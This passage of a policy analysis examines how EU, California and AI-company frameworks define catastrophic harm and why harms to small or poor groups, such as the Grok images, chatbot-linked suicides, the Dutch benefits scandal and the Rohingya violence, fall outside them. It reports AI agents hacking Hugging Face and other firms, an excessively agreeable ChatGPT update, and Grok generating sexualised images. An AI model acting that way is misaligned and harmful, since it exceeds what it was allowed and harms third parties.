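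When companies gather background information, they can choose methods such as interviews and community consultations about a model's effects on people, "including vulnerable groups". The second draft went a little further by naming effects on vulnerable groups among the sources of risk that companies had to consider, but the final text refers only to the vulnerability of the social or ecological environment.

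A company can estimate severity with a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. One of the Code's examples is a matrix of percentages and euros of damage, but a euro total, like a dollar total, does not show who bears the damage. Companies must also define risk levels by model capabilities for the four specified risks, and for any other risk that such levels suit. The Code therefore allows companies to consider how harm is distributed but does not make the result depend on it.

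### What companies assess, and what the Commission enforces

Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company could therefore consider discrimination, decide that it is not a systemic risk, and leave no public record of the decision.

Companies' published frameworks concentrate on a few frontier dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also covered harmful manipulation. Neither set a threshold for discrimination, though both companies signed the Code. On the public evidence, companies' thresholds do not depend on who would be harmed. METR (2025) has published a template framework, based mainly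 on the Code, for an imaginary developer that wants to address "potential catastrophic risks". The template suggests how easily a reader can treat the Act's broad category of systemic risk as a narrower one about catastrophes, though it is not evidence of what real companies do.

What the Code covers also affects enforcement for companies that signed it, because the European Commission (2025) promised to focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, so it could in principle face broader questions about fundamental rights than a signatory.

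The Commission could settle some of this through guidance. In a note to the second draft, the AI Office observed that all providers must interpret systemic risk the same way, whether or not they sign the Code, and that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines. The chairs of the drafting groups later urged the Commission to announce that it would enforce these duties only for risks specific to the frontier. That would make it harder to bring discrimination back into scope. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, which the Commission says is meant to help them apply the Code consistently.

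On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their availability, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the first test of the rules, which began after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), partly because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market.

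By 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The agents had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. The Commission evidently did not need mass casualties before it acted. But hacking and loss of control are among the Code's specified risks, so these cases are unlikely to settle when discrimination against a minority counts as a systemic risk.

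## What do AI companies' own frameworks count?

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, before any of these laws took effect, and could choose their own definitions of severe harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now define it either with totals far above California's or in words without numbers. None of their definitions mentions who suffers the harm. The companies mostly act on what a model can do, and an ability that threatens a city usually threatens a village too, so the size of the totals matters less.

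### How large the harm has to be

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, sets the highest figures in current use. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or if economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Read literally, that means at least 2,000 people or $200 billion. An attack that killed everyone in four communities of 400 would fall short. Thieves who took $800 from each household, as in case D, would have to rob 250 million households to reach the financial figure. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms.

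OpenAI counts "economic damage", a broader category than the damage to or loss of property that California's SB 53 counts. OpenAI's total would therefore include wages lost when an attack closes a workplace. That wording suits people who have an income but little property, though it will rarely make a difference to them because the threshold is $200 billion.

Anthropic's first policy used similar figures, giving "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes and criticises this wording in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, has no such figures. Anthropic now uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the term, for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential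 threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, its yardstick is an event with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Both descriptions are about the whole world, and a small people could disappear without making any global system less stable.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has two grades of harm. At a "Critical Capability Level", a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 Google added a lower "Tracked Capability Level", for harm that is significant but not severe. The glossary uses "severe" and "significant" to explain the levels but defines neither word. If a chemical attack killed the 40 people in case B, an assessor at Google could call the harm severe because the community had lost a tenth of its members. Another assessor could call it significant,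 or neither, and an outsider could not show that either assessor was wrong. Google has not set a Tracked Capability Level for cyberattacks, so the framework would cover a hack that robbed 100,000 poor households only if the harm counted as severe.

| Framework | Deaths or injuries | Financial harm | Cases A to D that cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None |
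| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion in property damage or losses in one incident | A and C |
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No figure | No figure | None |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | No figure | No figure | Unclear |

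The five definitions contain nothing about which group the victims belong to, or that group's size or wealth. Under the three that use numbers, whether a harm qualifies never depends on which people suffer it.

### Separate definitions for the law

OpenAI appears twice in the table because it wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for regulators. When OpenAI (2026) announced it in May, the company said that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework takes its figures from SB 53, except that it mentions fatalities but not serious injuries. The omission probably has no legal effect, because OpenAI offers the figures as examples of what its definition includes, and a company cannot narrow a statute by paraphrasing it.

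The same document is OpenAI's public summary for the EU's Code of Practice. The Code's longer list of possible risks includes discrimination, but OpenAI names only the four categories of systemic risk that the Code obliges every signatory to assess, and discrimination is not one of them. Harmful manipulation is one of the four. OpenAI's examples of it are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion, so a fraud that talks poor families out of their savings does not fit well. OpenAI's approach to measuring manipulation risk is still exploratory.

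Anthropic also keeps its legal definition separate, in its compliance documents for SB 53. In a policy proposal for governments, Anthropic (2026) recommends that the law define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, which sets a far lower bar than the company's own voluntary policy. The company reasonably explains that the voluntary policy covers only the risks it prioritises most, while its usage policy and its research on social impacts deal with others. One of the proposal's criteria for which companies the law covers is $500 million in revenue, adjusted for inflation. The proposal does not suggest adjusting California's $1 billion damage threshold for inflation.

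The legal definitions cover more harms to small groups than the voluntary ones do, because their threshold is 50 deaths rather than thousands. But the harms in cases B and D still fall below the legal threshold.

### What the severity figure decides

Companies use their definition of severe harm early on, when they choose which capabilities to watch. The Frontier Model Forum, as the first section noted, looks for risks whose effects would be felt on a large scale. OpenAI has five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework. It tracks a capability most closely if the resulting risk is:

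- plausible, meaning that there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable, so that tests can follow the capability closely;
- severe, with at least one plausible scenario that reaches the totals above;
- net new, because nobody could have produced the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or nothing feasible can repair it.

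Suppose a model makes it very cheap to defraud poor households through conversation. The path to harm is obvious, evaluators can test how persuasive a model is, the low cost may be new, and the losses are immediate. The risk would probably meet every criterion except severity, which would require a plausible scenario with $200 billion in losses. OpenAI does not list persuasion among the capabilities it tracks or those it is still researching.

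Biased lending against a minority would be less likely to qualify, because older software discriminated too and the damage builds up slowly and is in theory reparable. Whether a harm is "irremediable" also depends on who has to repair it, which OpenAI does not specify. A loss that a rich country can repair in a month may be permanent for a community without doctors, insurance or lawyers.

For each capability it chooses, OpenAI writes a threat model (an account of how the capability could lead to severe harm) and derives two capability thresholds from it. "High" means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" means that it creates a new kind of danger. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. This test does not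 depend on the number of victims. A safeguard that stops a beginner from making a nerve agent protects the 400 people in case B along with everyone else, even though their deaths would not have met OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Comparing OpenAI's two documents helps show how much the severity figure affects the capability thresholds. The governance framework's casualty figure is at least 40 times lower than the Preparedness Framework's. Yet OpenAI describes the governance framework's top two tiers for biological and chemical weapons in almost the same words as High and Critical, and the top two cyber tiers are also very close. The more likely explanation is that OpenAI wrote the legal document around thresholds it already had. Its announcement describes the new framework as applying relevant parts of the existing approach. OpenAI may instead have decided that any model able to help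 kill 50 people could also help kill thousands, which is believable for a contagious disease but less so for a poison or an attack on one hospital. If OpenAI did reuse its thresholds, even a threshold that took account of who was harmed would change little unless the company also rewrote its threat models.

The most important decision under the framework so far also rested on ability. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra met that level because, with suitable tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

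OpenAI is revising the framework, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives reasons related to monitoring, alignment and security during training and deployment, but does not mention the definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, likewise organizes its safeguards by stage, from research to external release.

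Anthropic also applies a test that compares total risks with total benefits. It promises to explain in its regular risk reports whether it believes that the risks of training or deploying its models are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". As with the standard in the FRONTIER Act, the people who benefit need not be the people in danger.

### Where the companies' numbers came from

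Kasirzadeh examined the first version of Anthropic's policy as a problem of measurement. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so a company infers it from signs such as test results and then assigns the model a safety level. This measurement is valid if it captures what it is meant to, and reliable if different assessors get the same answer. Kasirzadeh found six problems with the policy, including that its figures for deaths and damage had no clear and rigorous justification. The policy could as easily have set the threshold at 10,000 or 100,000 deaths, or at hundreds of millions of dollars in damage.

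Whoever makes the choice gains power. A developer could argue for a higher death-toll threshold to place its system in a lower risk class and avoid stricter rules. Kasirzadeh wanted international groups of AI researchers, ethicists, economists and policymakers to work out the figures and the reasons for them. One question for these groups was which principles should guide "the valuation of human life across different regions".

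A count of deaths gives every life the same value wherever the person lived, but a difficulty arises when a threshold also counts money. If the two halves of SB 53's threshold mark equally bad outcomes, one death or serious injury corresponds to $20 million. On the same assumption, the lowest literal reading of OpenAI's figures gives $100 million. Neither OpenAI's definition nor the California committee's analyses justify the ratio or the use of one. The ratio is the same for every region, but an attack can destroy more property in a rich place, so a threshold that treats lives equally can still be met more easily there.

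Two of Kasirzadeh's other objections concern harm with several causes. Anthropic's first policy counted only devastation that "an AI model" directly caused. That left out cases in which several models, each below the threshold, together exceed it, and cases in which AI is one cause among many. SB 53 partly meets the second objection, because it requires only that a model contribute materially to the harm. It does less about the first, because its single-incident rule does not add together harms from separate small incidents caused by separate models.

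Since 2024, Anthropic has dropped the figures and the wording on direct causation from its definition. This ends the argument over which number is right but makes the measurement less reliable, because assessors will find it much harder to agree on whether a global system has been fundamentally destabilised than on how many people have died. OpenAI still uses the kind of figures that Kasirzadeh criticised and gives only a general reason for keeping them high. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues described the companies' thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification, so the objection remains after several new versions of the frameworks.

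### The formula and its missing victims

Anterola and colleagues approach the problem from the other end, by estimating how much harm a given capability would add. As the first section explained, they get the expected yearly harm from each route of attack, j, by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success:

E[Hⱼ] = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ

Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance that an attack with several stages succeeds by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage, given success in the earlier ones. If a hacker has a 50 percent chance of getting into a network and then a 20 percent chance of taking it over, the attack has a 10 percent chance of success. They add up the extra harm from AI across all the routes. AI could raise the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm per success. In their main calculation, they let AI increase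 the number of attempts on every route and the chance of success for all but the most skilled attackers, and they hold the harm per success constant.

To compare the theft in case D with a theft from a bank, suppose criminals make a million attempts on poor households, succeed in 10 percent of them, and take $800 each time. Other criminals make ten attempts on banks, succeed in 10 percent of them, and take $80 million.

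- Households: 1,000,000 × 0.1 × $800 = $80 million
- Banks: 10 × 0.1 × $80 million = $80 million

The inputs show that one route consists of many small thefts and the other of a single large one, but not whether the $800 came from poor or rich households. Summing over routes discards even the size of each theft. Tracking which group bears the loss would require a second subscript alongside j.

For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of $500 billion in worldwide harm a year, excluding any harm added by AI, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They take the estimate from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier figures and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and data on worldwide cybersecurity spending. The estimate includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence,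 but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations.

By comparison, the FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,300 per complaint. Anterola and colleagues treat this total as a lower bound, and it would badly understate the problem if used alone. But the larger estimate contains little direct information about what people in poorer countries lose, because the researchers scaled it up to the world from two victim surveys in rich countries.

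The team then divides the $500 billion among ten routes. For password theft and account takeovers, for example, it assumes 80 million attempts, a 10 percent success rate and $10,000 per success, which comes to $80 billion. The team chose the values to make the ten routes add up to the baseline, so the split illustrates the method and is not evidence of who loses how much.

With those assumptions, they estimate that making a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, available to the public through an online interface would add about $67.9 billion in harm a year. Around 73 percent of this, or $49.65 billion, would come from high-volume attacks that need little skill, such as phishing, email fraud against businesses and common malware. The estimate excludes any benefit from AI that helps defenders. If defenders offset all the harm from low-skill attacks, about $18.25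 billion would remain.

Most of these attacks would individually fall far short of $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues present their figure as a yearly total and use California's $1 billion only as a rough reference point. This difference matters for harm that falls on many people with little money. If each attack counted as a separate incident, the single-incident rule would exclude the whole $49.65 billion. A yearly total would include all of it but still would not show who lost the money.

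For biological weapons, the team counts casualties, because converting deaths into dollars would add a disputed assumption. It does not estimate expected deaths, because sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that there is almost nothing to check an estimate against.

The biological model could specify who the victims are, because the method that Anterola and colleagues follow describes each scenario by its attacker, target and means of attack. They vary the attacker and the means but always set the target as "civilian population", since researchers usually think about biological attacks in terms of mass casualties. They concede that a threshold built on such scenarios would respond later than SB 53, which covers attacks that are orders of magnitude smaller. This choice of target leaves out smaller events, such as an attack on an isolated community of 400.

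### What a common unit buys

The main benefit of measuring harm in one unit is that outsiders could compare companies, which they often can't do now. For cyberattacks, OpenAI bases its thresholds on what a model can do, while Google bases its threshold on how much harm the model adds, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not the other's. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy named cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

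Anterola and colleagues illustrate the result with two models from April 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI rated its model High and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview triggered no requirement under it, despite being the more capable model. If all companies had to estimate expected harm the same way, they would gain less from choosing vague thresholds or having none, and careful companies would face less pressure to relax theirs.

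A common unit also makes it possible to calculate how tightly a company must restrict access. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access, lower for vetted users, and possibly higher when anyone can download the model. To bring $67.9 billion in added harm below $1 billion, the factor must be no more than about 0.015. Auditors can use that limit to check a company's promise to serve only trusted customers. However, the limit is only as reliable as the $500 billion baseline, and the researchers guessed the exposure factors for particular kinds of access.

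Companies' results are comparable only if every company counts the same thing, and a total is the easiest thing to agree on. If one company gave extra weight to losses among the poor, its results would no longer be comparable with its rivals' unless they adopted the same weights. This is a fair reason to start with a plain total. Any such weights would be better included in a shared method than in one company's framework, because a single revision would then apply to every company.

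Such a revision might still not change the threshold. The lowest cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose depends on whether a model can complete the whole simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget, and they write that it would stand even if the harm estimates changed. Counting the victims differently could, however, change how tightly a company should restrict access to a model.

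## Which harms to particular groups do the thresholds leave out, and do other laws catch them?

Four documented cases show what the American definition of catastrophe leaves out: the sexualised images that people made with the chatbot Grok, deaths linked to chatbots, the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, and Facebook's role in violence against the Rohingya of Myanmar. The last two involve older algorithms that no frontier AI law would cover, so they only illustrate kinds of harm. None of the four would meet the whole definition, because all of them fall outside the legislature's list of pathways to catastrophe. The total harm is seldom too small to qualify. The number of Rohingya killed far exceeds the 50-person threshold, and the Dutch families' losses probably exceed $1 billion.

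### Millions of images, no casualties

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot owned by one of Elon Musk's companies, to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that it posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted just over three million sexualised images of men, women and children.

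The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives 23,000 as a minimum. But because the estimate is based on only 101 images, sampling error alone means the figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

These are counts of images, not of people. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that two state attorneys general say Grok's output victimised millions of people, but one woman may appear in many pictures, and nobody has published a count of individuals. The campaign group also counted swimwear as revealing clothing, so its total includes images that differ greatly in severity. There is clearer evidence about who appeared in the images. AI Forensics' *Flash Report* found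 that 81 percent of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, and that 92 percent of all the women depicted looked younger than 30.

Under California's definition, a humiliating picture is not a death, a serious injury or a loss of property, so 300 million pictures would not meet the threshold, just as three million did not. A court could perhaps accept severe psychological harm as a serious injury, since the act does not define the term, and more than 50 women may well have suffered it. But the claim would still fail the single-incident rule, because many users made separate requests. The harm also did not come through a pathway the definition covers. Making a sexual image is neither help with a weapon nor one of the listed crimes, which the model must also commit without meaningful human oversight.

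### Deaths that come one at a time

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities. In April 2025 a 16-year-old in California died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Both teenagers' parents sued. Reuters reported that a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment died after falling in March 2025 while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman.

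There is no reliable count of such deaths. An allegation in a lawsuit does not establish that a chatbot caused a death, and suicide usually has several causes. The number of people exposed is easier to estimate. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people if the service has 800 million weekly users. This figure is a poor measure of harm, because many of these people would have been at risk without a chatbot and some may have found it helpful.

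The single-incident rule matters most here. If chatbots contributed to 500 suicides in a year, a regulator would most naturally count them as 500 incidents with one victim each. A lawyer might argue that a faulty model update is a single incident, however many users it affects. OpenAI withdrew such an update in April 2025 because it made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. Even if that argument succeeded, the case would fail because the listed pathways include murder and assault but not encouraging or assisting a suicide, which California treats as a separate crime.

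### Two older cases in which the total is large enough

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. Applicants without Dutch nationality received higher scores, as Amnesty International explained in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Officials investigated people with high scores and stopped their payments, and a small mistake on a form often led them to demand back everything a family had received. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wrongly accused, and the government has since recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. Families with low incomes and immigrant backgrounds were heavily over-represented.

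The state pays each recognised parent at least €30,000. If that roughly matches what each family lost, 40,000 families lost €1.2 billion, so the total probably exceeds the $1 billion threshold. The case is still excluded because the harm came from thousands of separate decisions over many years rather than one incident, and because a welfare agency's bad risk scores are not a listed pathway. Some of the damage, such as the careers and marriages that broke down under the debt, would also not count as lost property.

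The Rohingya case far exceeds the threshold on deaths alone. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority of perhaps a million people, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, surveyed the refugee camps and estimated that violence killed at least 6,700 people in the first month. A UN fact-finding mission later called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

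Most people in Myanmar at the time went online mainly through Facebook, and soldiers with fake accounts were among those who used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya. The UN mission called it a useful instrument for this. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's ranking algorithms had also promoted hateful posts. The company admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. No one knows how many people would have died without Facebook, since the persecution began decades before Facebook existed and the army planned the campaign itself.

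If a frontier model had ranked those posts and contributed materially to the killing, the toll of at least 6,700 deaths would be at least 134 times the threshold, and a court might accept a military campaign as one incident. The case would still fail on the pathways, because software that pushes a hateful post to the top of a feed does not help with a chemical or biological weapon, commit murder itself or evade anyone's control.

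| Case | Is the total large enough? | Does the single-incident rule exclude it? | Do the listed pathways exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok images | No number of images would be | Probably | Yes |
| Chatbot deaths | Unknown | Yes, on the natural reading | Yes |
| Dutch benefits | Probably, in money | Yes | Yes |
| Rohingya | Yes, in deaths | Arguable | Yes |

A threshold that accounted for how harm is distributed would not change any of these results by itself. If California counted deaths as a share of the victims' community but kept its list of causes, the Rohingya case would still fall outside the law. People who want a catastrophe law to cover such harms have to argue about which causes it lists as well as how it counts victims.

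### Can other laws deal with the rest?

Defenders of the present thresholds can reasonably reply that a catastrophe threshold only sets the scope of one regime and leaves other harms to other laws, just as aviation law leaves car crashes to the highway code. Separate regimes are also practical, because rare disasters call for threat models and tight security before a release, whereas a flat ban or a right to sue may suit an everyday abuse better. OpenAI similarly says that its wider safety work covers lesser harms. But the strength of this defense depends on the other laws, which differ greatly in how quickly they worked and what they gave the victims.

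| Case | What caught the harm | When | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok images | Investigations, state lawsuits, a new EU ban | Investigations within weeks; the ban after eleven months | Restrictions on the tool; main investigations and state lawsuits still open |
| Chatbot deaths | Lawsuits by families; companion-chatbot statutes | First lawsuit after eight months; statutes after nearly two years | Private settlements; duties towards later users |
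| Dutch benefits | Data protection law and a parliamentary inquiry | After several years | A fine, and at least €30,000 for each recognised parent |
| Rohingya | A lawsuit against the company | After four years | No known compensation from the company |

The Grok case offers the defence its best evidence. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that the EU's ban on "nudification" began to apply on 2 December 2026. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), nobody may sell, supply or use an AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has no minimum number of victims, so it protects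 one woman as fully as a million, which a catastrophe threshold could not do.

But the ban came eleven months after the images, and authorities already had laws they could have used. Vergnolle points out that X had published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act and that none mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or closely related to it. The Commission's inquiry was still open in December 2026. The omission weakens the defence because it shows that a company that decides for itself what a law covers can leave the same harm out of two regimes.

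Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Within three days, X said it had stopped Grok's account from making intimate images, but Conger and colleagues report that the Grok app and website still allowed sexual images in private. In February, Ofcom described the limits of its powers over chatbots. Britain's Online Safety Act mainly regulates services on which users share material with each other, so a chatbot that answers one user in private can fall outside it. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that by October Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law, and that Reuters had found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

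Virginia and Oregon sued Musk companies in November 2026 under their consumer-protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that the state wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, an order to stop, and the surrender of any improper gains. The company says it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool. Many of the women in the pictures may never have used Grok, and such civil penalties normally go to the state, so a victory could punish the company without compensating the women.

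Removing existing images is a further problem. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. The association was sometimes loose, such as a leftover search result or a page that put a politician's portrait beside a link to a nudifying tool. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Shultz and colleagues note that the EU sets no fixed deadline for taking such images down, while US and British rules now require removal within 48 hours. The EU's strongest duties also apply only to the largest platforms, although most of the images are on small sites, often based abroad. In September, Ofcom warned British platforms that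 they had only weeks left to introduce newly required measures against intimate-image abuse.

Courts acted on chatbot deaths before legislatures did. The Florida boy's mother sued Character.AI in October 2024, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle with several families on undisclosed terms. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. SB 243 also lets an injured person sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. It gives extra protection to users whom the operator knows to be minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break.

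Neither statute requires a minimum number of deaths. But an adult with dementia or psychosis gets only the general protections, which may not help much if the danger is a delusion rather than suicidal thoughts. The stronger safeguards depend on age, which is much easier for a legislature to define than vulnerability.

In the Netherlands, other laws eventually caught the harm. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the tax authority in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. A year later the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, or about €106 for each of the first 26,000 parents, for using nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way. The compensation scheme has been worth far more to families than the fine, but for many it arrived after years of debt, and it could not undo evictions or childhoods spent in poverty.

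A duty to look for such harm in advance would have been more useful. The EU's AI Act includes one for systems that help decide who receives public benefits, because it classes them as high-risk. Before using such a system, a public body will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights and identify the groups it is likely to affect. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The Code of Practice's drafters relied partly on other sections of the Act to deal with discrimination when they moved it off their main list, but some of those sections do not yet apply.

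The Rohingya have had the least help. Refugees sued Facebook's parent company in California for $150 billion in December 2021, but US law shields platforms from most claims over what their users post. The company also refused refugee groups' request for $1 million for education in the camps. Regulators now pay more attention to ranking algorithms. The European Commission has provisionally found that TikTok's recommendations draw users into "rabbit holes" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). But the Digital Services Act protects people in the EU, and a minority in a country with a hostile government and little influence over foreign companies still has no comparable regulator to turn to.

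So the defence is strongest for a familiar abuse in a place with active regulators. It is weakest for victims abroad and for new harms that no legislature has considered. The nudification ban and the companion statutes do impose duties in advance, but lawmakers wrote them after the first victims had come forward. SB 53 requires companies to look for catastrophic risks before anyone has been hurt, but people outside its scope mostly don't benefit from that early search. California could fill this gap without lowering its threshold to one victim, by creating a separate duty to look for smaller or more concentrated harms.

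### What experts include in a catastrophe

The listed pathways also cover less than what many specialists worry about. Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, among them inequality and the concentration of power. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's estimates and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

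The survey's definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as well as intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did not have to limit their answers to one incident or choose from a list of causes.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
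| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 18.0% | 11% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Not given as a number in the text | 11% |

The experts considered a catastrophe from inequality or concentrated power almost as likely as one from weapons and cyberattacks, assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning that companies and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. SB 53 lists weapons and some cyberattacks as pathways, but it would not cover an economic upheaval that impoverished millions of people.

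These percentages are averages of personal judgements, and they are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for power centralisation under business as usual runs from 12.1 to 24.8 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Of those who gave a region, 79 percent came from North America or Europe and two people came from Africa, so the survey captures little of how people view catastrophe in the places where poor and exposed populations are largest.

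The survey's scale takes some account of the treatment of particular groups, with separate columns for discrimination and human rights. But it rates "apartheid-like conditions" as only severe, its fourth level, and oppression as catastrophic only "at global scale". Amnesty International described Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya as apartheid in 2017. On this scale, neither that system nor the thousands of killings that followed would be a catastrophe, even though most of the Rohingya in Myanmar lost their homeland.

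An early version set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion. The researchers raised it to $100 billion, partly because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change makes sense if "catastrophe" is meant to describe something exceptional, but it also means that a harm can stop counting as one simply because it has become common, which is a poor result for people who suffer it regularly.

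### When separate harms accumulate

Some philosophers argue that a catastrophe could consist of many smaller harms. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken a society until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived.

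Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, develops a related argument in three steps. AI will cause several different harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance, accidents and lower wages. These harms will interact, so that the result is much worse than if each had occurred alone. And the combined harm will be large enough to cause or amount to a catastrophe. If H(1, 2, …, k) is the harm from k factors acting together, the second step claims that

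H(1, 2, …, k) is much greater than H(1) + H(2) + … + H(k)

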